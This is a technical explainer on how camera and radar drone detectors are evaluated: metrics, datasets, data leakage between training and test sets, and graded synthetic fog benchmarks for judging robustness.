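# Testing the robustness of drone detectors: adversarial benchmarks for cameras and radar

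## How drone detectors work and how their accuracy is measured

A drone detector is a machine-learning model that searches sensor data, usually camera images or radar echoes, for small uncrewed aircraft and reports each one's location and the model's confidence in the detection. Airports, armies and police forces run these models inside larger counter-drone systems. Testing a detector's robustness means measuring how much accuracy it loses when fog, noise or deliberate manipulation degrades the input. The test compares two accuracy scores, so its result depends on how those scores count hits and errors.

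### From the first echo to a decision

When a small quadcopter flies towards an airport, a radar or a radio receiver usually detects it first. *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), a set of technical notes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, classes radars and radio receivers as primary sensors because they can raise an alert on their own, and treats cameras and microphones as tools for checking that alert. Some radars then automatically point a camera at the target. In the camera image, a detector draws a box around the object, a classifier assigns it a label such as "drone" or "bird", and a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path. An operator sees all of this on a screen and decides whether to believe it and whether to alert the control tower.

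Each handover from radar to camera adds delay. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives the total delay as the sum of the radar's own delay, the time the camera needs to find the target, the time to identify it, and the communication time between radar and camera. The camera search is the part that can take seconds. That may be tolerable for a single target, since a racing drone flying at 80 kilometres per hour needs a little under four minutes to cross a 5-kilometre protection zone, according to *Drone Incident Management at Aerodromes* (2021), a manual from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The delay matters much more if the system repeatedly points its camera at birds.

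And cameras do go after birds. The FAA warns that a bird or an airliner crossing the field of view can draw the camera away from its target. The classifier may then be perfectly right about the bird while the drone flies on unconfirmed. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing the Skies*, a survey of the field, treat detection, classification and tracking as separate tasks with their own methods and test data, and a system can fail at any one of them while doing well at the others. (None of them establishes what the pilot intends. The FAA is blunt that detection systems cannot.)

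A radar transmits radio waves and measures their reflections, which gives position and speed at long range, day or night. Weather can affect radar, and the FAA advises buyers to ask how different types of weather affect the particular model, although *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) says that weather has no effect. A visible-light camera records shape and colour, and produces a picture that a person can check. An infrared camera records heat, so it works in the dark, but a distant drone appears with very little texture.

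A radio receiver picks up the signals that pass between a drone and its pilot, and with several antennas it can locate either one, as the US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* explains (UAS, for unmanned aircraft system, is the official term for a drone with its controls). *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025), a paper on using mobile networks as radar, recommends combining radio receivers with radar because radar doesn't depend on those signals. Microphones can pick up the harmonics of propeller noise, which birds do not make.

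Engineers can merge these sources by combining the raw data, the features that a model extracts from each sensor's data, or each sensor's detection output. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) reviews the results and finds that combining complementary sensors consistently helps. For example, Svanström and colleagues cut false alarms by adding sound to camera-based detection. However, most of these systems do not explicitly estimate how reliable each sensor is. This matters for robustness because a fused system still has to respond sensibly when one of its sensors gives bad data.

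### Why ten pixels are not enough

A drone's width in an image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. Suppose a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 30-degree field of view. A 35-centimetre quadcopter is then ten pixels wide at about 130 metres, and a Harris hawk with a wingspan of 115 centimetres is ten pixels wide at about 420 metres. A single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so width alone cannot distinguish the drone from the hawk. A longer lens increases both distances but narrows the field of view.

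*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) classifies targets by the area of the box around them. Those from 8 × 8 up to 16 × 16 pixels are "very small", and those below that are "extremely tiny". The boundary is at 8 pixels because YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides the image into grids, the finest of which has a step of 8 pixels. A drone ten pixels across covers little more than one cell, and the detector has to distinguish rotor arms from wings using about a hundred pixel values, many of which are sky.

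*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) notes that birds resemble drones in apparent size, outline and path, which is why developers now routinely include birds in training data as deliberate near-misses. *EventRadar* (2026) describes how, as a target gets farther away, a detector may still find a suspicious blob after the evidence that the blob is a drone has degraded.

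Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, measured how much the image features of birds and drones overlap in paired visible and infrared footage. They fitted a statistical distribution to a fixed set of features for each class and calculated the overlap between the two distributions, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of an ideal classifier that uses those features. For targets of 12 to 16 pixels, the bound was 0.148 in visible light, 0.198 in infrared and 0.046 with both together. If the fitted distributions are right, even the ideal classifier might mislabel up to about 15 targets in 100 from the visible image alone. A neural network can do better by learning richer features, but it can also learn quirks of its training footage and do worse on footage from elsewhere.

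Detectors can also use movement over time. *Distinguishing a Drone from Birds Based on Trajectory Movement and Deep Learning* builds a classifier on flight paths alone, using simulated data. Gong and colleagues are less enthusiastic about flight paths because some birds fly much as drones do, and the system must observe an object for longer before it can classify it.

### Rotors and wings in a radar echo

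Radar can also confuse drones with birds. *Bending-Aware Spectrogram Correlation for W-Band Quadcopter Detection* points out that small drones reflect weakly and fly at speeds that overlap with those of birds. Echo strength and speed are therefore not enough to tell them apart, so designers look at how the target's parts move.

When an object approaches a radar at speed *v*, the Doppler effect shifts the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. The body of a drone or bird produces one such shift. Its rotors or wings move relative to the body and add further shifts around that one, a pattern called the micro-Doppler signature. The tip of a blade of length *L* turning Ω times a second moves at 2π*L*Ω, so the largest shift it can add is 4π*L*Ω/λ. A 13-centimetre blade turning 100 times a second has a tip speed of about 82 metres per second and adds a shift of up to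 roughly 50 kilohertz on a 94-gigahertz radar.

Bird wings move far more slowly than drone rotors. Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, recorded three drones and four trained birds of prey with two radars, at 24 and 94 gigahertz. The birds beat their wings 4 to 6 times a second, at wing speeds between 2 and 12 metres per second. On a spectrogram, a chart of frequency shift against time, drones and birds look clearly different. Rotors spread the echo into a wide band on both sides of the line from the drone's body, while wings produce separate flashes in time with the wingbeats.

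The echo from the rotors was 20 to 40 decibels (100 to 10,000 times) weaker than the echo from the drone's body, whereas the echo from a bird's wings ranged from a tenth as strong as its body's to about equal. As a drone gets farther away, its rotor signature should therefore be lost in the noise well before the echo from its body. This fits with the remark by Gong and colleagues that radars normally classify targets at shorter range than they detect them. Birds also do not always flap, so a missing wingbeat is poor evidence that a target is a drone. Rahman and Robertson's birds mostly flapped at take-off and landing and glided in between, and a seagull that strayed into the beam left it without a single wingbeat.

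The experiment shows convincingly that the signatures differ. It is less informative about how often a classifier would be correct in real use, because there were few targets, and they flew straight towards or away from the radar and stayed within about 120 metres.

### Counting hits and errors

Every detector raises an alarm when its signal or confidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets it detect weaker signals but also causes more false alarms, so a sound measure of accuracy has to account for both effects. For radar, echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range at which a radar registers a given drone means accepting echoes sixteen times weaker. Gong and colleagues show a radar screen so full of false alarms that only a few large ships stand out as real detections. They use a classifier to filter out most of the clutter.

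For cameras, the scorer must also decide when a detection counts as correct. The usual rule compares the detector's box with one that a person drew around the drone, and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and 0.5 is a common pass mark. An error of a few pixels lowers the IoU more for small targets. If a 10 × 10 pixel box is off by two pixels sideways and two down, the boxes share 64 of the 136 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.47. With a pass mark of 0.5, the scorer counts a missed drone and a false alarm, although the box would have pointed an operator to the right patch of sky. The same error with a 100 × 100 box gives an IoU of 0.92.

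Now suppose a test contains ten drones and the detector raises twelve alarms, of which eight match a drone and four match nothing. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 8/12 or 0.67. Recall is the share of drones that the detector finds, 8/10 or 0.80. Both depend on the threshold, so rank the alarms by confidence, and say that the top four are correct and that false and correct ones alternate after that:

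| Alarms accepted | Correct | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole table in one number. Each drone's score is the precision at the point in the ranking where the detector finds it, or zero for the two it never finds. AP is the average of all ten scores: (4 × 1.00 + 0.83 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.67 + 0 + 0) / 10, or about 0.695. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes.

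AP@0.5 requires an IoU of only 0.5, while AP@0.5:0.95 is stricter because it averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Dong and colleagues list one detector that scored 0.913 on AP@0.5 and 0.612 on AP@0.5:0.95 on the same dataset. They also list one method that reached an AP@0.5 of 0.970 on one public dataset and 0.498 on another. They warn against comparing numbers across papers because datasets, labels and metrics all vary.

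None of these scores accounts for time, so the false-alarm rate also matters to an operator. This is the number of false alarms per hour, though some tests count per image instead. If the twelve alarms, four of them false, came during a two-hour trial, the rate is two per hour. If the same system runs for a 30-day month in which only ten drones appear and it again finds eight, it also raises 1,440 false alarms. Precision drops from 0.67 to below 0.01 because drones appear less often, even though the detector is unchanged. The Drone vs. Bird challenge, a contest in finding drones in video while ignoring birds, sensibly uses more than one measure. *Drone vs. Bird Detection* compares three entries from 2020 by detection rate, false-alarm rate and average precision, and finds their strengths somewhat complementary. The figures also depend on whether a test counts single frames or whole tracks.

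### Three errors and who pays for them

A detector can miss a drone or raise a false alarm. It can also find an object that the classifier then mislabels. If a test scores birds and drones as separate classes, a drone labeled "bird" counts as both a missed drone and a false bird detection. If the test scores only drones, the same error counts only as a missed drone, and the developer can't tell from the score whether to fix the detector or the classifier.

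A drone that a detector misses can endanger people in aircraft and on the ground below. In 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone on the approach to New York's JFK airport, according to ASIS International's *Drone Reports Near U.S. Airports Reflect Rising Issue for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The aircraft landed safely, an inspection found no damage, and the FAA opened an investigation.

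The harm from a wrong label depends on the action it leads to. Mistaking a drone for a bird endangers passengers, while a false alarm caused by a bird can stop traffic. Correctly labelling an object as a drone also doesn't show whether it is authorised to be there. FedEx, for example, flies drones at Memphis airport to inspect aircraft and watch fences. ICAO's *Recommended Mitigation Efforts for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Threats at Airports* (2026), a paper that the United States presented to a regional meeting of civil aviation directors, suggests that airports keep a list of authorised flights so that they do not send scarce responders after approved operators.

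False alarms cost money if someone acts on them. EASA estimates that closing a runway for 30 minutes costs between €325,000 and €514,000 in delays at the ten largest European airports. The airport itself pays little of the cost of a closure. Wendt, Voltes-Dorta and Suau-Sanchez (2020), in *Estimating the costs for the airport operator and airlines*, simulated closures of Frankfurt airport in the week before Christmas. A six-hour closure cost the airport about €0.35 million in lost charges and the airlines €2.3 million in hotels, meals and vouchers. A 48-hour closure cost the airport €3.3 million and the airlines €34.3 million. Passengers bear the delay itself, and after the Gatwick closure of 2018 the UK regulator held that airlines owed them no compensation because the event was extraordinary. An airport that sets its detector's threshold low therefore passes most of the cost of a needless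 closure to others. This supports Wendt and colleagues' conclusion that airlines and airports should share the investment in drone defence.

It is hard to say how many airport closures are needless. The Dutch drone expert Wiebe de Jager warns in The Star's *Drone incursions* (2025) that many drone scares turn out to be false alarms, but often nobody finds out. Copenhagen airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025 after sightings of flying objects. The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026) reported that nine months later investigators could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been there. Danish police had by then gone through more than 7,000 reports from around the country without confirming one, and admitted that they had lacked suitable equipment, according to Swissinfo's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran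 cierre del aeropuerto* (2026). The armed forces separately concluded that drones had flown over military sites that September. The Copenhagen sightings have no known answer of the kind a test set provides for every image, so nobody can count the closure as a false alarm or as a correct one.

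## What drone-detection datasets contain and omit

A drone-detection dataset is a collection of recordings in which people have marked where the drones are. These labels provide the correct answers that the Copenhagen investigators lacked, but testers can count errors only in scenes that someone has recorded and labelled.

### Three kinds of data called "adversarial"

Papers on drone detection use the word "adversarial" for naturally hard scenes, simulated degradation and optimised inputs. A naturally hard scene is an ordinary recording in which the drone is hard to spot, for instance because it is tiny or passes behind a tree. Simulated degradation is fog, noise or blur that a program adds at a chosen strength, without targeting a particular detector. An optimised input is an image that an algorithm has altered, usually within a limit on how much it may change, until a particular model makes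 a mistake on it.

Good results on cluttered city footage show that a detector copes with clutter, but they are weak evidence of how it would fare against an opponent who searches for its mistakes, since nobody was searching for any when the footage was shot. The literature blurs this distinction. Dong and colleagues, for example, write that a series of public drone-tracking contests features "adversarial or cluttered scenarios", but clutter alone doesn't make a scene adversarial. More usefully, they conclude that the datasets they reviewed have gaps in adversarial robustness and that stealth and jamming are still sparse in open data.

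A search found no established public benchmark of optimised attacks on drone detectors, though one may exist. Such a benchmark would be awkward to build because each attack image is optimised against a particular model. A fixed set of images would test other detectors only on transfer, which is whether an attack that fools one model also fools another. The builders would therefore have to publish the attack procedure and its limits as well as the images. Without a shared benchmark, researchers choose their own detector, footage and limits, so their results are hard to compare.

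### Five camera datasets

Anti-UAV300 is the oldest of a family of tracking datasets. For *Anti-UAV*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2021) filmed drones by day and night with visible-light and infrared cameras side by side. Anti-UAV410 reuses the infrared footage and adds about 150,000 labelled drones, mostly in open country. In *CST Anti-UAV*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that both datasets contain too many large drones against clean backgrounds. They spent a year filming small ones over cities, buildings and mountains.

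Two other datasets focus more on objects that resemble drones. Svanström, Alonso-Fernandez and Englund (2021) recorded drones, birds, aeroplanes and helicopters at and near three Swedish airports for the Drone Detection Dataset, which they describe in *A dataset for multi-sensor drone detection*. Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) rendered all the images for *SimD3* in a game engine.

| Dataset | Sensors | Size | Target scale | Distractors | Difficult data |
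|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-UAV300 | Visible, infrared | 318 video pairs, 586,000 boxes | 2.5% of infrared boxes have a diagonal of 30 pixels or less | No labelled class | Natural |
| Anti-UAV410 | Infrared | 410 videos, 438,000 boxes | 33% | Few | Natural |
| CST Anti-UAV | Infrared | 220 videos, 240,000 boxes | 95% | Pedestrians, vehicles, birds, aeroplanes | Natural |
| Drone Detection Dataset | Visible, infrared, microphone | 650 ten-second videos, 203,328 frames, 90 sound clips | Most infrared drone clips show a drone 5 to 15 pixels wide | Birds, aeroplanes and helicopters, all labelled | Natural, daylight only |
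| SimD3 | Simulated visible camera | 178,639 images | From 5 pixels to a fifth of the image | Birds, partly labelled | Simulated fog and snow |

None of the five offers optimised inputs.

The percentages for the first three come from Xie and colleagues, who sorted the boxes by diagonal length. Only 858 of the roughly 294,000 infrared boxes in Anti-UAV300 have a diagonal of 10 pixels or less, compared with 78,224 in CST Anti-UAV. A detector could therefore score very well on Anti-UAV300 despite being tested on very few drones that small.

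The Drone Detection Dataset has small targets for a different reason. Its infrared camera has only 320 × 256 pixels, so a drone 40 centimetres wide shrinks to 5 pixels at 60 metres, where the "distant" category begins. Swedish rules required the pilot to keep the drone in sight, which kept every flight within 200 metres and in daylight. That is a small part of a 5-kilometre protection zone. Because pixel width also depends on the lens, results from this dataset carry over better in pixels than in metres. Its strength is the labelled distractors, including gulls and crows with an average wingspan about twice the width of the medium-sized drone. (Pandat and colleagues list radar among its sensors, but it has none.)

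SimD3 contains 15 drone models, eight of them carrying boxes, bags or other loads, and eight bird models. Some images also contain flocks that the makers deliberately left unlabelled, so that a detector has to treat them as background. The game engine can render the same scene in clear air and then in fog or snow of increasing strength, which would be impossible to film. This makes SimD3 suitable for controlled tests, but Pandat and colleagues report only that bad weather lowers accuracy notably, without giving figures. AVID-C, which Raghavan and colleagues derived from the Drone Detection Dataset, instead applies graded noise and blur to real footage.

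### Empty skies and text on the screen

Nearly all the footage from an airport camera shows a sky without drones, but Anti-UAV300 contains little footage of this kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) reports that a drone is present in about 94% of the dataset's visible-light frames and 99% of its infrared frames. The remaining 1% of the infrared footage is about 3,000 frames, or two minutes of video, which is too little to estimate false alarms per month. SimD3 is better in this respect because 29% of its images show birds and no drone, but its birds are computer models. The Drone vs. Bird contest includes real birds but doesn't label them, so its scorers can't tell a false alarm on a bird from one on a cloud without looking at the images again.

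Real recordings also contain artifacts of the camera itself. Many infrared cameras write the time, the compass heading or an aiming mark over the picture, and Anti-UAV410 contains all three. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* shows detectors raising false alarms on single characters of such text, which suggests they had learned to use the overlay as a cue. A detector that relies on this text will behave differently on a camera that displays none. The paper also gives an example in which a detector lost a drone when the camera automatically readjusted its contrast, even though the drone stayed visible in the following frames.

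Datasets also differ in how they label drones. Some draw the box tightly around the body, while others include the arms and blurred propellers. On a target of ten pixels, that choice alone can decide whether a detection overlaps the label enough to count as correct. Labels can also be wrong. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) traced some poor results on the Drone vs. Bird data to annotation errors rather than missed drones.

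### Radar datasets are scarce

Dong and colleagues list 22 public drone datasets, only two of which include radar. mDrone (2021) contains 100 radar sequences with about 60,000 frames, recorded at ten frames per second, and gives the drone's position in three dimensions. It has only one type of target, so it can test whether a model locates a drone but not whether a classifier can tell a drone from a bird. Its makers used it to locate drones with an error of about 9 centimetres.

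MMAUD (2024) combines radar with cameras, microphones and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It has 50 sequences, about 45,000 frames and six types of target, with the flight path of each as the label. Teams have used it mostly to combine data from different sensors. One merged camera, radar and lidar data and correctly identified which of four drone types was present in 81% of cases.

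Their list may well be incomplete, and it leans towards cameras, but it fits with what they report about individual studies. One of the earliest classifiers of micro-Doppler signatures, from 2016, came without public data, and so did a 2024 detector that combined radar with a camera. Nobody outside those teams can rerun the original tests, or add noise to the same echoes and measure what changes. The shortage of public radar data is unfortunate because radar is usually the first sensor to raise an alert.

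### What 35.92% state accuracy means

Xie and colleagues trained and tested 22 versions of recent trackers on Anti-UAV410 and again on CST Anti-UAV. The best state accuracy was 67.69% on Anti-UAV410 and 35.92% on CST Anti-UAV. Jiang and colleagues devised this measure for videos in which the drone sometimes leaves the picture. If the drone is visible in a frame, the tracker's score is the overlap (IoU) between its box and the true box. If it isn't, the tracker scores 1 for reporting that there is no drone and 0 for drawing a box. The published figures average these scores over the frames of each video, then over all videos.

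Suppose that a drone is visible in 900 of 1,000 frames, that the overlap between the tracker's boxes and the true boxes averages 0.40 in those frames, and that the tracker correctly reports the drone's absence in 60 of the other 100. The state accuracy is (900 × 0.40 + 60) / 1,000, or 42%. The tracker may have found the drone in all 900 frames and still scored 42% because its boxes were slightly misplaced.

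An error of a few pixels reduces the overlap more for a small target than for a large one, which could explain some of the gap between the two datasets. Xie and colleagues also scored the trackers by the distance between box centres, which does not penalise small targets in this way. The GlobalTrack tracker's score still fell from 85.25 to 58.72 on this measure, so the drones in CST Anti-UAV are harder to follow.

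The two headline scores come from different trackers, SiamDT on Anti-UAV410 and GlobalTrack on CST Anti-UAV. The change of tracker makes little difference, since GlobalTrack alone fell from 66.42% on the first dataset to 35.92% on the second. Each tracker was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the drop of about 30 points reflects harder scenes, not unfamiliar ones. To test GlobalTrack on unfamiliar footage, Xie and colleagues trained it on Anti-UAV410 and tested it on CST Anti-UAV, where it scored 30.96%, about 5 points lower than when it was trained on CST Anti-UAV.

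### Testing on someone else's footage

Five points is at the mild end. Pandat and colleagues trained two detectors on a mixture of SimD3 and DUT Anti-UAV, a set of 10,000 real photographs that is unrelated to Anti-UAV300. One was a standard YOLOv5 and the other their own modified version. They then tested both on two real datasets that neither had seen, LRDD and VisioDect. The scores are mAP at an overlap of 0.5:

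| Test images | Standard | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| SimD3 and DUT Anti-UAV together | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| DUT Anti-UAV alone | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| LRDD | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| VisioDect | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The second row shows that the synthetic images inflate the average score. The detectors did clearly worse on real photographs than on the mixture, even when the photographs came from a source they had trained on. On VisioDect, both detectors lost more than three quarters of their original score, and the modified one found 37% of the drones instead of 91%.

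*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* reports the same kind of loss using only real infrared footage. A detector trained on Hamburg2, a dataset from a harbour and a university campus, scored 0.685 on held-out Hamburg2 videos, 0.291 on CST Anti-UAV and 0.002 on LRDDv3, a set of infrared images taken from a flying drone. The scoring required an overlap of only 0.25 between predicted and true boxes, so slightly misplaced boxes do not explain the drop. *LRDDv3* (2026), the paper that introduced that last dataset, reports a visible-light test in which a detector trained on the Drone vs. Bird videos scored 0.484 on Det-Fly, a set of photographs of drones taken from the air. Dong and colleagues list detectors trained on Det-Fly itself that scored 0.93 and 0.96, though on different splits of the data.

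A change of dataset can thus reduce accuracy as much as a deliberate test, such as simulated fog or an optimised attack. The Hamburg2 detector's mAP came within 0.002 of zero, the lowest possible score, although nobody had tried to fool it. The two detectors trained on SimD3 lost more than three quarters of their scores on VisioDect. A 10-point loss measured in simulated fog, on footage from the detector's home dataset, doesn't include the loss from changing datasets, which may be much larger, so a buyer needs both measurements.

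Transfer between datasets can work well in one direction and poorly in the other. Detectors trained on CST Anti-UAV and LRDDv3 scored 0.732 and 0.746 on Hamburg2, both better than the detector trained on Hamburg2 itself, and the LRDDv3 detector did so with little more than a third as many training frames. Scores collapsed when going from Hamburg2 to LRDDv3. One likely reason is that LRDDv3 shows heat in false colours, while the other datasets use shades of grey. But LRDDv3 also differs in viewpoint and scenery, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

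Hamburg2 helps show how the camera affects detection because two infrared cameras recorded the same flights, though from different viewpoints. A detector trained on the first camera's images scored 0.614 on the second's, almost equal to the 0.625 of a detector trained on the second camera. In the reverse direction, the score was 0.459 against 0.690, so the change of camera, lens and viewpoint reduced accuracy by a third even though the flights were the same.

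The choice of model mattered much less than the training footage. Seven versions of YOLO, all trained on CST Anti-UAV, scored between 0.648 and 0.759 on its test videos. A single version, trained separately on each of five sets of footage, scored between 0.131 and 0.747 on the same videos. Anyone comparing two detectors should probably ask about the training footage before the architecture.

### When neighbouring frames leak

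The scores above are reliable only if the training and test data are properly separated. At 25 frames a second, neighbouring video frames are 40 milliseconds apart and almost identical. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of frames to training and 20% to testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. For the other 96% or so of test frames, the detector has already trained on a near-copy, so it can score well using memorised details such as a particular roof and cloud. This fault is called data leakage.

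*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) examines the effect in recordings of drone radio signals, which developers cut into short segments. Each recording has one label and its own background interference, so a classifier can infer a segment's label by recognising the background. Shulman simulated a task in which no method could exceed about 65% accuracy on new recordings, then varied how distinctive each recording's background was. When he split segments randomly between training and test sets, accuracy was 63% with no distinctive background and 100% with a strongly distinctive one. When he held out whole recordings instead, accuracy with the strongly distinctive background was 50%, which is chance level.

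The inflation from leakage approaches 1 − *A*, where *A* is the best accuracy attainable on new recordings, so leakage inflates accuracy most on the hardest tasks. It also depends on the number of recordings. If a classifier uses *d* features and has *R* recordings of each of two classes, even a simple linear rule can almost always memorise each recording's label when 2*R* is below about *d*. Adding more segments from the same recordings does not prevent this. For video, the number of separate scenes therefore matters more than the number of frames. The Drone vs. Bird training data contains over 100,000 frames but only 77 videos. CST Anti-UAV also contains exact repeats, because its makers stored a slower camera's output at 25 frames a second.

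Shulman then tested whether a classifier could tell two drone models apart in DroneRF, a widely used set of real radio recordings, using four recordings of each model. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.74 with a random split and 0.46 with whole recordings held out, which is no better than chance. DroneRF has only one recording without a drone, so it does not allow a valid test of whether a drone is present.

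Leakage does not always inflate scores this much. *EchoHawk* (2026) removed similar leakage from drone sound recordings, and one classifier's detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate fell from 0.937 to 0.875. The evidence for cameras is weaker. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), which covers detecting people from the air, reported a recall of 32.7% on a dataset's published split and 12.3% on a split that kept related images together. The two tests also had different false-alarm rates, and according to the paper, the gap is not a clean measure of leakage. How far leakage has inflated published scores for drone video is therefore unknown.

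The remedy is to assign each recording entirely to training or to testing. The test videos of Anti-UAV300 and CST Anti-UAV are independent of the training videos. Their validation clips, which developers use for tuning, come from the same recordings as the training clips, so validation scores may overstate how well a detector performs on new recordings. Hamburg2 also separates locations, using the harbour for training and the campus for testing. In SimD3, the clear, foggy and snowy versions of a scene have to stay in the same split, or the weather test will reuse scenes from the training data.

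Leakage can also occur between datasets. Anti-UAV410 contains the infrared videos of Anti-UAV300, and AVID reuses footage from the Drone Detection Dataset. Dong and colleagues credit one infrared detector with generalising well because it scored 0.948 on Anti-UAV300 and 0.927 on Anti-UAV410. Because the two datasets share so much footage, the second score adds little evidence that the detector generalises.

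## Controlled tests with fog, rain, blur and noise

A corruption benchmark changes a single condition, whereas switching datasets changes the scenery, camera, drones and weather all at once, making it impossible to trace a drop in accuracy to any one of them. Researchers use software to add fog or noise to labelled recordings in graded steps, then run the same detector on every version. The drone stays in the same place in the image, so the original boxes remain correct and any change in the score comes from the corruption. Plotting the score against the strength of the corruption gives a severity curve. Because the corruption does not target a particular model, the curve does not show how well the detector would withstand optimised attacks.

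### How a program adds fog

Fog scatters some of the light from a scene out of the camera's line of sight. It also scatters daylight into that line, which lays a pale veil over the picture. The usual formula covers both effects:

*I* = *J* · *t* + *A* · (1 − *t*), with *t* = e^(−β*d*)

Here *J* is the brightness of a pixel in the clear image, *I* its brightness in fog, and *A* the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission *t* is the share of the scene's light that gets through. It falls exponentially with the distance *d*, and falls faster when the fog density β is higher.

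If *t* is the same for a dark drone and the bright sky behind it, the veil adds the same amount of brightness to both. It therefore cancels out of the difference between them, which becomes *t* times its original value. A drone that was 100 grey levels darker than the sky, on the usual scale of 256, is 11 levels darker at *t* = 0.11.

An ordinary photograph doesn't record *d*, so the tester has to supply it. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to estimate relative depth from a single image, and rescaled its output to run from 0 to 1. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used a formula that doesn't depend on what the image shows. It sets *d* to the square root of the image's longer side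 in pixels, minus 0.04 times the pixel's distance from the centre. In a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, *d* is 43.8 at the centre and about zero in the corners, so the fog is thickest in the middle and the corners stay clear.

The two methods measure distance on different scales, so their values of β are not comparable. Pouladi and colleagues used five levels from 0.4 to 3.6, and Levy Birkental and colleagues used ten from 0.05 to 0.14, but the smaller values produce the thicker fog. Transmission gives a fairer comparison. At β = 3.6, Pouladi and colleagues' method leaves 2.7% of the original contrast at the farthest point of the scene. Levy Birkental and colleagues' method leaves 0.2% at the centre of a full-size frame at β = 0.14, and only 11% at its lightest level.

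### Ten levels of fog

Levy Birkental and colleagues published their benchmark, which uses the visible-light half of Anti-UAV300, with 280,067 labelled drones, in October 2026. They trained YOLOv5m, a medium-sized version of YOLO with about 21 million parameters, on clear frames only, and tested it on 91 videos from separate recordings, in clear air and at each fog level. They then trained a "fog-aware" version on an equal mix of clear and foggy frames, keeping every foggy copy of a video in the same split as the original. They trained each version three times from different random starting points (seeds).

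The table shows averages over the three seeds for selected levels. It uses mAP@0.5:0.95, the strict form of mAP. The contrast column is calculated from the depth formula for a full-size frame.

| β | Contrast left at image centre | Clear-trained: precision | Clear-trained: recall | Clear-trained: mAP | Fog-aware: recall | Fog-aware: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.567 | 0.896 | 0.515 |
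| 0.05 | 11% | 0.866 | 0.745 | 0.373 | 0.862 | 0.496 |
| 0.06 | 7% | 0.800 | 0.580 | 0.278 | 0.844 | 0.482 |
| 0.07 | 5% | 0.727 | 0.382 | 0.188 | 0.816 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 2% | 0.320 | 0.187 | 0.088 | 0.760 | 0.408 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.258 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.709 | 0.365 |
| 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.146 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.536 | 0.243 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.085 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.093 |

The detector trained on clear footage lost a third of its mAP at the lightest level and 96% at the heaviest. The standard deviation between seeds was at most about 0.02, so random variation in training doesn't explain the drop. Every run used the same 91 videos, so comparing seeds doesn't show how the result would vary with other footage.

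The 96% figure is less informative about the detector than it seems. At the centre of the heaviest fog, even a black drone on a white sky would differ from its background by about half a grey level, and an 8-bit image stores only whole levels. No detector could find a drone that the fog program has removed from the image. Results from the middle of the curve, where the drone is faint but still present, are more informative.

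The detector lost mAP fastest between β = 0.05 and β = 0.07. Per 0.01 of β, it lost 0.039 between clear air and 0.05, 0.095 between 0.05 and 0.06, and 0.090 between 0.06 and 0.07. Levy Birkental and colleagues describe the loss as front-loaded, with the steepest drop at the onset of fog. That drop looks steepest partly because their first step, from clear air to β = 0.05, is five times as large as each later step.

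The benchmark's lightest fog also leaves only 11% of the contrast at the image centre. Pouladi and colleagues tested lighter levels, which leave 67%, 45% and 20% at the farthest point. They ran two trackers on detections from DUT Anti-UAV videos and scored them with MOTA, which is 1 minus the misses, false alarms and mixed-up identities as a share of the drones present. At the lightest level, detectors trained on clear images lost almost nothing. At the 20% level, the smallest of three detectors fell from 1.000 to 0.265 on one video, while the next size up still scored 0.988. All three scored zero on that video at the heaviest level.

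The two studies suggest that a detector can tolerate losing much of the contrast and then fails over a fairly narrow range. This supports the conclusion of Levy Birkental and colleagues that testing only "clear" and "foggy" conditions is inadequate. In their tests, β = 0.07 is halfway between clear air and the heaviest fog. A straight line between the scores at those two ends would predict an mAP of 0.29 at that level for the clear-trained detector and 0.30 for the fog-aware one, but the measured scores were 0.188 and 0.463.

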